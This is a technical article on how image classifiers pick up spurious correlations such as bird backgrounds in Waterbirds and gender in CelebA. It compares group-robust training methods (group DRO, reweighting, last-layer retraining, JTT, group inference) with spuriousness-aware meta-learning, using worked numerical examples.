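# Spuriousness-aware meta-learning for image classifiers, compared with group-robust training

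## What spurious correlations do to an image classifier, and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns from labelled examples, and training favours any feature that helps to predict the label, even one that has nothing to do with what the class means. If nearly all the training pictures of gulls and ducks show water, water predicts the label almost as well as the bird does, and a network that relies on the water will misclassify a gull in a forest. The association between class and background is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it holds in the training data but may fail in new data.

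Researchers have developed two families of remedies. The older, group-robust training, divides the training images into groups by class and accompanying cue, and raises accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The newer estimates how much the classifier relies on each of many candidate cues, then trains it on a long series of small tasks in which the cues change, a technique borrowed from meta-learning. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024) proposed its main example, SPUME, in *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers*.

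### Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset that both families of methods use as a test. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to distinguish waterbirds, which are seabirds and waterfowl such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds, which are all the other birds.

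The background here is the *spurious attribute*, a feature that accompanies a class in the training data without defining it. The bird's shape is a *core feature*, which defines the class. A *group* consists of all images that share a class and a value of the spurious attribute, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. A *group label* records which group an image belongs to.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
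|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

These counts come from Zheng and colleagues. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,018 training images for the last group, but the groups sum to the total of 4,795 that Sagawa and colleagues report only if that count is 1,057. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on its usual background. The validation set, used for tuning, and the test set split each class evenly between the two backgrounds so that the rare groups have enough images to measure.

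A classifier that ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" whenever it detects water, and "landbird" otherwise, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. On the test set, it is right on 2,255 + 642 = 2,897 of 5,794 images, or 50%. Its accuracy is 0% on both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

The training score does not reveal this, and neither would the score on a validation set with the same skew. *SpurBreast* (Won, 2025) deliberately creates this problem with breast MRI scans. In the training and validation scans, for example, the patient's ethnicity is correlated with the presence of a tumour, but the test scans lack this correlation. A model that exploits it can score well on the training and validation sets but worse on the test set.

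Ordinary training does little to discourage the background rule. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) picks the network parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the training images, where the loss of an image is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the right class. Sorting that average by group gives

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, \hat L_g(\theta),$$

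with $n_g$ the number of training images in group $g$, $n$ the total, and $\hat L_g$ the average loss within the group. Waterbirds on land carry a weight of 56/4,795, about 1.2%. The two groups on which the background misleads carry 5.0% together.

This arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, though. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM until it classified every training image correctly, the 56 waterbirds on land included. On new images it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. So the network had fitted the rare images without drawing the right lesson from them, presumably by memorising them one at a time. Part of the reason may be what Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, call simplicity bias: networks tend to pick up simple, prominent features before complex ones, and a lake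 that fills the frame is simpler than the shape of a bill. (A network at 60.0% is of course well above the 0% of the pure background rule. It uses the bird as well, just not enough.)

### Worst-group accuracy and the accuracy gap

*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. For a classifier $f$,

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g(f).$$

The *accuracy gap* is average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy. The background rule has a worst-group accuracy of 0% and a gap of 50 points on the Waterbirds test set.

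The gap can mislead on its own, because a coin toss scores about 50% in every group and so has a gap of about zero. A low worst-group accuracy also does not prove that a classifier relies on the background. A classifier that labels every image "landbird" does not use the background, yet it scores 77.8% on the test set and 0% on both waterbird groups. Finding the cause requires looking at the accuracy of each group.

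Papers also differ in how they compute average accuracy. Zheng and colleagues use the standard average over the test set. Sagawa and colleagues weight the accuracy of each test group by that group's share of the *training* set, because they had balanced the test set artificially. With their weights, the background rule has an average accuracy of 95.0% and a gap of 95 points between average and worst-group accuracy. Real networks show the same effect on a smaller scale. For ERM on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report 97.0% on average and 63.7% on the worst group after tuning, a gap of 33.3 points. Zheng and colleagues report 66.4% on the worst group and a gap of 23.8 points, which implies an average of 90.2%. Most of the difference between the two gaps comes from the averages, probably because they are weighted differently. Gaps from different papers are therefore hard to compare, while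 worst-group accuracy does not depend on the weights.

Even plain ERM's results depend on the training settings. Yazdan Parast and colleagues report 74.6% on Waterbirds for their ERM network, also a ResNet-50, compared with the 60.0%, 63.7% and 66.4% above. An improvement over ERM therefore means little without knowing which ERM baseline was used.

### CelebA, and a test group of 180 images

Waterbirds is artificial, but CelebA, the other dataset often used in this literature, consists of real photographs of celebrities. Its classes are blond and non-blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender as the dataset records it.

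| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| Total | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

In this dataset, by contrast, gender alone is a poor predictor of hair colour. The rule "women are blond, men are not" is right on only 55.1% of the training images, while always answering "non-blond" is right on 85.1%. The training data still give a classifier a reason to discount blond hair on a man, since 2.0% of the men are blond, compared with 24.2% of the women. In the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, ERM reaches 94.9% accuracy on average and 47.8% on the worst group. Such a failure has little effect on the average, because a classifier that got every blond man wrong would lose only 0.9 points of plain test accuracy.

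Papers also use different versions of the CelebA training set. Yazdan Parast and colleagues, following earlier work, include only 24,267 non-blond images, equal to the number of blond ones. They keep the 1,387 images of blond men and leave the validation and test sets unchanged.

The 180 blond men in the test set are a problem for measurement. If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is $p$ and the test set holds $n$ images of that group, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

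$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At $p = 0.85$ and $n = 180$, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, so a classifier with a true accuracy of 85% will typically score between 80% and 90%. Each photograph changes the score by 0.56 points. For the smallest Waterbirds test groups, with 642 images each, the standard error at the same accuracy is 1.4 points. If two classifiers both had a true accuracy of 85% on blond men and their errors were independent, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 3.8 points. The standard error is usually smaller because both are tested on the same photographs, and how much smaller depends on how many mistakes they share.

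Sagawa and colleagues report this binomial error with their results, but the "±" in later papers often means something else. Yazdan Parast and colleagues report 89.2% ± 0.2 for their own method on CelebA, where 0.2 is the spread over three training runs. All three runs were tested on the same 180 men, so the spread measures variation from retraining and excludes the sampling error, which is still about 2.3 points at that accuracy. A lead of one or two points on CelebA is therefore weak evidence that a method is better, even when the reported spread is small.

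Small groups also make it harder to choose between models using the validation set. Even after balancing, the smallest Waterbirds validation groups have 133 images each, which gives a standard error of 3.1 points at 85% accuracy. If Sagawa and colleagues had drawn their 1,199 validation images with the skew of the training set, about 14 would show a waterbird on land, and the standard error for that group would be 9.5 points. They warn that tuning by worst-group accuracy may be harder and noisier in practice for this reason. During training, Garg and colleagues accept a deeper version of their model only if its estimated worst-group accuracy stays within 1.96 standard errors of the best so far.

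### Levels of group information

Computing worst-group accuracy on the test set requires group labels, however the classifier was trained. Methods differ in how many group labels they use before testing and what they use them for.

| Group labels the method uses | Examples | Images to label, Waterbirds | Images to label, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set, for fitting (and validation set, for choosing a model) | Group DRO | 5,994 | 182,637 |
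| Validation set, for fitting | DFR | 1,199 | 19,867 |
| Validation set, only for choosing a model | JTT, HSFM | 1,199 | 19,867 |
| None | ERM, SPUME | 0 | 0 |

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. DFR, or last-layer retraining, freezes a trained network and refits only its final layer on group-balanced data. JTT ("just train twice") is a reweighting method that trains a second network with extra weight on the images the first misclassified. HSFM is the meta-learning method of Yazdan Parast and colleagues.

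Garg and colleagues use a coarser division into training labels, validation labels and none, which groups DFR with JTT. Yazdan Parast and colleagues separate the two, and their finer division seems right. Both methods need the same amount of annotation, but DFR fits network weights to the labelled groups, while JTT uses them only to compute one score for each candidate model.

Group labels can raise worst-group accuracy substantially even when researchers use them only to choose the model, so a ranking that mixes methods with different access to labels mostly reflects that access. Yazdan Parast and colleagues cite worst-group accuracies for JTT of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA when validation group labels are used to choose the model. Zheng and colleagues, who withhold group labels from every method in their comparison, list JTT at 62.5% and 40.6%. Other settings may differ between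 the two sources, so model selection may not account for the whole drop. But *Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark study, also cites a loss of over 20% in worst-group test accuracy when researchers choose the model by its average validation accuracy.

All but one of the correction methods compared in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) require labels.

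### Meta-learning

Meta-learning trains a model on many small learning problems, called *tasks*, so that what it learns on one set of data works on another. Each task has a *support set* of labelled images from which the classifier learns. It also has a *query set* of other images from the same classes, used to measure the resulting classifier's loss.

Training repeats two steps. In the inner step, the algorithm builds a classifier from the support set. In the outer step, it measures that classifier's loss on the query set and adjusts something the inner step took as given, such as the starting weights or the feature extractor (the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers, its feature vector). Optimising one set of variables according to how well a model fitted under them performs is called *bilevel optimisation*.

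The best-known version, MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), dates from 2017 and uses gradients in both steps. Starting from shared weights $\theta$, the inner step moves them a little way downhill on the support loss $L_S$,

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_S(\theta),$$

with $\alpha$ the step size, and the outer step changes $\theta$ so as to reduce the query loss $L_Q(\theta')$. The result is an initialisation from which a few gradient steps suffice for a new task. By the chain rule the outer gradient is $(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_S(\theta))\,\nabla L_Q(\theta')$, so an exact version has to differentiate through the inner step, which costs time and memory. HSFM does this too, but only for the final layer of a frozen network, and its outer step changes the support features instead of the starting weights.

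Prototypical networks, also from 2017, do without gradients in the inner step. They average the feature vectors of the support images of each class and use the averages, or centroids, as the classifier. A *centroid classifier* assigns a new image to the class whose mean feature vector is most similar to the image's own. SPUME takes this route, with the cosine of the angle between two vectors as the measure of similarity. If $\mathbf w_k$ is the centroid of class $k$ and $h(x)$ the feature vector of image $x$, the probability of class $k$ is

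$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\tau \cos(\mathbf w_k, h(x)))}{\sum_{j} \exp(\tau \cos(\mathbf w_{j}, h(x)))},$$

where $\tau$ is a scaling constant. The outer step then trains the feature extractor $h$. Because the inner step is only an average, Zheng and colleagues put the cost of this part of the training close to that of training a standard classifier.

To see how this relates to spurious correlations, suppose the feature extractor outputs two numbers. The first is +1 for a waterbird's shape and −1 for a landbird's, and the second is $+b$ for a water background and $-b$ for land. The size of $b$ is how much the features emphasize the background. If the support set contains only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, the centroids are $(1, b)$ and $(-1, -b)$.

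If the query set has the same pairing, a waterbird on water lies exactly on its class centroid for any $b$. With $\tau = 5$ the loss is 0.00005 regardless of $b$, so the outer step does not change $b$. If the query set instead contains a waterbird on land, its feature vector is $(1, -b)$ and its cosine with the waterbird centroid is $(1-b^2)/(1+b^2)$. At $b = 3$ that cosine is −0.8, compared with +0.8 for the landbird centroid. The classifier mislabels the bird with a loss of 8.0, and the outer step reduces $b$. At $b = 1/3$ the two cosines swap and the loss falls to 0.0003.

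Only the difference between support and query images pushes the classifier to stop relying on the background. If the tasks were chosen carelessly, meta-learning would leave that reliance mostly intact, which is why building the tasks is such a large part of these methods.

### What a practitioner has to know

A team first has to establish which labels are available. For CelebA, the top level in the table requires an attribute label for each of 182,637 photographs. Someone also has to identify the attribute before anyone can annotate it, and that may be harder than the annotation. A team with only class labels can still train for robustness, but it has to get candidate attributes or groups from another source, such as the images that a first network misclassifies or automatically written captions.

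Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that someone has defined, so it can miss spurious attributes that appear after deployment. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the two metrics they report on Waterbirds and CelebA measure robustness only to the specific correlations that the group labels describe. The *Reproducibility study* considers one attribute at a time, though it acknowledges that several can be active at once. Listing more attributes helps only up to a point, because each binary attribute doubles the number of groups. In one experiment, Sagawa and colleagues combined five binary attributes with two hair colours, which produced 64 groups.

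New data can differ from the training data to varying degrees. In Waterbirds, only the proportions change, and the training set has at least 56 images of each kind found in the test set. Combinations absent from the training data are harder. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tests this on ColorMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, by leaving one group out of training. Group DRO then reaches 44.1% accuracy on the worst group, against 72.7% in a run with the correlation at 90% and no group left out. In the version of MetaShift that Yazdan Parast and colleagues use, the test backgrounds are new. The training images show cats on sofas and beds and dogs on benches and bikes, while the test images show both animals with shelves. New data can also contain an attribute that nobody thought to list, such as a mark that a hospital's new scanner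 leaves in the corner of every image, and group labels from before deployment don't cover it.

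## Group-robust training with and without group labels

### The group DRO objective and its algorithm

Group DRO replaces ERM's average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_g \hat L_g(\theta).$$

The name refers to distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to minimise its loss on whichever distribution in a chosen set, the *ambiguity set*, gives the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues use the set of all mixtures $\sum_g q_g P_g$ of the training groups, where $P_g$ is the distribution of images in group $g$ and the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the highest loss over all mixtures equals the highest loss on any single group. The set covers any change in the proportions of the four Waterbirds groups, but not changes in what the images within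 a group look like. A wider set could cover those changes too, but Sagawa and colleagues avoid one because optimising for implausible distributions can make a model overly pessimistic.

An earlier algorithm for this objective picked out the worst group at every iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and shifts the weights gradually. One update has four steps:

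1. Compute the loss $L_g$ of each group on the current batch of images.
2. Multiply each weight by the exponential of its group's loss times a step size: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta_q L_g)$.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta)$.

(In its basic form, the algorithm draws one group and one image from it at each step and updates only that group's weight.) Suppose all four weights start at 0.25, the step size $\eta_q$ is 0.5, and the network already relies on the background, so its losses are high on the two groups where the background is misleading.

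| Group | Loss | exp(0.5 × loss) | New weight | Weight under ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.05 | 1.03 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Landbird on water | 1.2 | 1.82 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.6 | 2.23 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

After one update, waterbirds on land carry 36% of the weight, compared with about 1% under ERM. If the losses stayed the same for ten updates, that group would carry 88% and landbirds on water 12%. In practice, the gradient step lowers the loss of the heavily weighted groups, and another group can then have a higher loss. The weights stop changing only when all groups that still carry weight have the same loss.

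Group DRO adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the error of the averaged solution shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Deep networks have non-convex losses, so the evidence that the algorithm works for them is empirical.

### Why group DRO needs regularisation

Once a network fits its training set perfectly, as the ERM network on Waterbirds did, every group's training loss is close to zero, so the same parameters minimise both the worst-group loss and the average loss. In the group DRO algorithm, $\exp(\eta_q \cdot 0) = 1$, so the group weights stop changing, and the gradients vanish whatever the group weights are. The remaining errors are on new images, which the group DRO objective does not include.

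Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the network from fitting the training set perfectly, in two ways. One was to strengthen the $\ell_2$ penalty, a term $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ added to the loss to discourage large parameters, by raising $\lambda$ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The other was early stopping, which ended training after one epoch (one pass through the training data) instead of 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

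| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence, usual penalty | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| One epoch | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Regularisation makes ERM worse on the worst group. A network that cannot fit every training image must misclassify some, and errors on the rare groups add least to the average loss. Under the strong penalty, ERM's worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds training set was 35.7%, against 97.5% for group DRO. When trained to convergence, the two methods performed similarly on CelebA, but group DRO was 17 points ahead on Waterbirds, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the methods as performing similarly in this setting. Perhaps group DRO's weights early in training still affect which of the many perfect fits the network reaches.

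Regularisation does not close the gap between training and test accuracy equally for all groups. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding a margin that depends on group size:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ \hat L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}.$$

$C = 2$ performed best on the Waterbirds validation set. It gives a margin of 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training has to reduce the small group's loss further. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and by 1.1 points on CelebA, while average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. At $C = 4$ the correction was too large, and the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

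Group DRO can improve on ERM even when the groups are not exactly right. In the CelebA experiment with 64 groups, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it was given gender and 37.8% for ERM.

### Reweighting and subsampling

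A simpler use of group labels is to fix the weights in advance. *Inverse-frequency weighting* multiplies the loss of each image in group $g$ by

$$w_g = \frac{n}{m\,n_g},$$

where $m$ is the number of groups. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets $4{,}795/(4 \times 56) = 21.4$, a landbird on water 6.5, a waterbird on water 1.1 and a landbird on land 0.34. Every group then contributes a quarter of the total loss. These are the equal weights from which the worked example of group DRO started, so inverse-frequency weighting amounts to group DRO with a step size $\eta_q$ of zero.

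Sampling each group with equal probability has the same effect on average, and Sagawa and colleagues chose it because earlier work had found it more effective. Over 4,795 draws, the network sees each of the 56 rare images about 21 times. *Subsampling* discards images until all groups are as small as the smallest. This avoids the repetition but leaves only 224 of 4,795 training images on Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 on CelebA.

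Fixed weights run into the same trouble with perfect fits as group DRO, since 21.4 times a loss of zero is still zero. They also have a weakness of their own. Equal weights need not produce equal losses, because some groups are harder to fit than others, and the weights do not respond to that. Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods after tuning the penalty and the stopping point of each, with binomial standard errors in brackets:

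| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | Equal group sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

MultiNLI is a text dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the spurious attribute. Equal sampling did worse than ERM on it, apparently because it gave the rare group too much weight and the others too little. On the two image datasets, most of the improvement over ERM comes from balancing alone. Group DRO leads equal sampling by a further 3.4 and 5.6 points, which is 1.5 to 2 standard errors if the two measurements are independent. That lead includes the benefit of the size margin $C/\sqrt{n_g}$, which the sampling baseline did not have. Without the margin, the group DRO networks in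 the regularisation experiments reached 84.6% and 86.0% on Waterbirds, below the equal sampling result here, although Sagawa and colleagues tuned those networks less thoroughly.

Idrissi and colleagues (2022) found in *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* that balancing classes or groups, by reweighting or subsampling, competes with more elaborate methods, trains faster and adds no hyperparameters. They also concluded that group information matters more for model selection than for training.

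In theory, group DRO and training with fixed group weights can give different solutions. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed set of weights gives the group DRO solution. For non-convex losses, they construct a counterexample with two data points, in which group DRO reaches a worst loss of 0.6 and every choice of fixed weights leads to 1.0. Even when suitable weights exist, finding them requires solving the group DRO problem first. It is less clear how often this difference matters for real image classifiers, and the results on Waterbirds and CelebA suggest that it doesn't matter much on those datasets.

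### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson's DFR, short for deep feature reweighting, applies balancing to a small part of the network:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary training set.
2. Freeze the feature extractor, and use it to compute the feature vectors of a second set of images with group labels, normally the validation set.
3. Subsample these images so that all groups are equally large, and fit a new final linear layer to them.

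The smallest Waterbirds validation groups have 133 images, so the balanced set holds 532. A ResNet-50 represents each image with 2,048 numbers, so the new layer has more parameters than there are images and also needs regularisation. Fitting this layer is still a far smaller problem than retraining the whole network.

A linear layer can only reweight the features that the extractor supplies. If DFR succeeds, the ERM network must already have represented the bird, and its errors came mostly from how the last layer combined the bird with the background. Retraining that layer on balanced data corrects this, because the background no longer predicts the class and a weight on it no longer lowers the loss. Published results support this account. Garg and colleagues list worst-group accuracies, taken from earlier papers, of 63.3% for ERM and 92.1% for DFR on Waterbirds, and 40.3% and 86.9% on CelebA.

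Some of the gain might come from the new images in the second set. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, report a version that takes the balanced set from the training data instead. It reaches 90.2% on Waterbirds, nearly as high as with new images, but only 80.7% on CelebA. So the Waterbirds features work well without new images, while on CelebA the new images seem to help.

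These networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes that include many birds, so they may have learned the shape features before the biased training on Waterbirds. DFR retrains only the last layer, so its accuracy is limited by the features the network already has. It does less well on a set of coloured digits where random label errors cap accuracy at about 75%. Jo and colleagues report 59.8% there for the version of DFR that uses training data, and 73.1% for group DRO, which also retrains the features.

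### Using a first network's mistakes in place of labels

When the training set has no group labels, methods most often infer the groups from the errors of a first network. If that network relies on the background, its errors indicate which images are likely to belong to minority groups.

JTT, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, does this in two stages. It first trains a network with ERM for a limited number of epochs and collects the training images that the network misclassifies, the error set $E$. It then trains a second network from the start on

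$$\sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i(\theta) + \lambda_{\mathrm{up}} \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss of image $i$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$ is a factor greater than 1. The first network has to stop early. Trained to convergence, it would classify every training image correctly and leave $E$ empty. The validation group labels usually serve to choose the stopping point and $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$.

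How well the error set matches the minority groups depends on the first network. Garg and colleagues give a formula for the case of two classes and a binary attribute. Let $\rho$ be the share of training images whose attribute agrees with their class, and suppose that the first network predicts the attribute instead of the class, except on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of images. It then errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the majority and $1-\varepsilon$ of the minority, and by Bayes' rule

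$$P(\text{minority} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

For Waterbirds, $\rho = 0.95$. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, minority images make up 72% of the first network's errors, about 14 times their share of the data. As the network gets noisier, this percentage falls to 50% at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 32% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, because the majority is 19 times as large and even a low error rate there produces many errors.

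The noisier values seem realistic, judging by the early-stopped ERM networks of Sagawa and colleagues. After one epoch on Waterbirds, their network misclassified 13.8% of the training images, or about 660. The two minority groups contain only 240 images, so they made up at most 36% of the errors. On CelebA the network misclassified 8.7%, or roughly 14,200 images. The training set has only 1,387 blond men, so they made up less than 10% of the errors. JTT's own first network may stop at a different point and have a higher share of minority images among its errors. Still, noise in the error set may help explain why JTT trails group DRO by more on CelebA (81.5% against 89.3% in the comparison by Jo and colleagues) than on Waterbirds (83.8% against 90.6%).

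JTT can therefore fail in several ways. If the first network stops training too soon, the error set $E$ fills up with majority images that it has not learned yet. If it stops too late, it has memorised the minority images and they drop out of $E$. Images with wrong class labels can also land in $E$, and the second network then gives those wrong labels extra weight. Jo and colleagues note, following earlier work, that Waterbirds mislabels three species of landbird, including the western meadowlark, as "waterbird". And if the bird is easier to learn than the background, $E$ picks out unusual birds, and upweighting them does not reduce reliance on the background.

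LfF ("learning from failure", 2020) avoids the choice of a single stopping point by training two networks side by side. The first is a deliberately biased companion. Its loss is $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the right class, and the gradient of this loss equals the usual gradient multiplied by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, an image at $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its normal influence and an image at $p = 0.1$ keeps 20%. Easy images thus dominate, and whatever shortcut makes them easy becomes stronger. The second network, the one meant for use, weights each image by its relative difficulty,

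$$w_i = \frac{\ell_i^{\mathrm{biased}}}{\ell_i^{\mathrm{biased}} + \ell_i^{\mathrm{second}}},$$

with ordinary cross-entropy losses on the right-hand side. A waterbird on land with losses of 2.3 and 0.8 gets a weight of 0.74, and a waterbird on water with losses of 0.05 and 0.4 gets 0.11. The companion has to be biased in the right direction, however. If it picks up the core feature first, the high weights go to images in which the core feature is hard to see, and a mislabelled image keeps a high weight for as long as the companion resists fitting it.

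EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning, 2021) infers groups from the behaviour of a trained reference classifier. It softly splits the training images into two sets so that the classifier violates an invariance condition as badly as possible. The condition is that no rescaling of the classifier's outputs should lower the loss in either set. For a classifier that uses only the background, the worst split separates images whose background matches their class from images whose background does not. Making the predictions more confident would lower the loss in the first set, and reversing them would lower it in the second. EIIL then passes the two sets to group DRO or a related method. In the table compiled by Garg and colleagues, it scores 87.3% on Waterbirds and 81.3% on CelebA, within a point of JTT on both. If the reference classifier makes little use of the background, the split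 follows some other pattern in its errors.

Other methods infer groups by clustering features or heatmaps from a trained network. GEORGE (2020) clusters the feature vectors within each class and runs group DRO on the clusters. It scores 76.2% on Waterbirds and 53.7% on CelebA in the same table, so its CelebA clusters evidently follow gender only loosely. ExMap (2024) clusters heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced the prediction, and reaches 92.5% and 84.4% on the same datasets. However, the *Reproducibility study* used a similar tool, SpRAy, to label groups in small datasets with very strong correlations, and found that it struggled with complex features and severe imbalance.

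### Latent groups inside the classifier

JTT and EIIL discard their groups once training ends, and the final network predicts only a class. The *neural classification tree*, introduced by Garg and colleagues in June 2026, keeps the groups as outputs of the network. It starts as an ordinary classifier with one output per class. After the first round of training, each class splits into an "easy" node for the training images that the network classified correctly and a "hard" node for those it got wrong. An image in node $\ell$ moves to node $2\ell$ if it was easy and $2\ell + 1$ if it was hard, so if landbirds are numbered 0 and waterbirds 1, misclassified waterbirds move to node 3. The network then trains to predict the node, first with the feature extractor frozen and then as a whole, and a third round can split the nodes again. The network assigns a new image to the node with the highest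 output, which gives its class and shows whether it resembles the easy or the hard examples of that class.

The hard nodes collect most of the minority-group images. On Waterbirds they capture 82.2% of the landbirds on water and 74.4% of the waterbirds on land, while the easy nodes keep 92.3% of the landbirds on land and 89.5% of the waterbirds on water. On CelebA the hard blond node captures 73.3% of the blond men. However, the hard nodes can also contain many majority-group images. If the rates for landbirds held on the training set, the hard landbird node would contain about 151 landbirds on water and as many as 269 landbirds on land. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that under severe imbalance, misrouted majority images can outnumber minority images in a hard node.

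The tree's worst-group accuracy is 88.0% ± 0.9 on Waterbirds and 86.1% ± 0.9 on CelebA, far above ERM in the same table and somewhat below group DRO (90.7% and 89.3%), which used all the group labels. Among the methods that used no group labels, ExMap does better than the tree on Waterbirds and worse on CelebA. On a version of the MNIST handwritten digits in which one class contains few eights, the tree did not improve on ERM (93.7% ± 2.5 against 93.9%), even though its hard node collected 71.4% of the eights.

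Garg and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to separate the groups. In a simple model with a spurious feature of strength 2 and a core feature of strength 1, the best single classifier has a worst-group error of 15.9%, while two specialised classifiers, one for each group, have an error of 1.3%. This comparison overstates the tree's advantage. The specialised classifiers do so well because they use the background in opposite directions for the two groups, which works only if every image reaches the right classifier. At test time the tree has to infer the group from the same image it is classifying.

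### Estimating group labels from a few annotated images

Groups can also come from a small set of images with true labels. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA, 2022) trains a network on such a set to predict the spurious attribute, labels the rest of the training data with its predictions, and then runs group DRO on the resulting groups. Because SSA fits a network to the labelled images, its use of labels is closer to DFR's than to JTT's. Jo and colleagues list it at 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA, against 90.6% and 89.3% for group DRO with true labels. On these datasets, group DRO performs about as well with estimated attributes as with true ones.

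PG-DRO, or probabilistic group DRO (2023), keeps the predictor's uncertainty. As Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, describe it, a predictor gives each image $i$ a probability $\gamma_{ig}$ of belonging to group $g$, and the loss of the group becomes

$$L_g = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{ig}\,\ell_i}{\sum_i \gamma_{ig}}.$$

A waterbird in front of a marsh might count 0.6 towards the water group and 0.4 towards the land group, so an ambiguous background harms training less than a wrong hard label would.

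SSA and PG-DRO avoid the need for a first network that misclassifies the right images, but they are vulnerable to errors in the predicted attribute. If the predictor classifies a misty lake as land, it puts ordinary waterbirds on water into the rare group, and group DRO then gives extra weight to images that the background already makes easy to classify.

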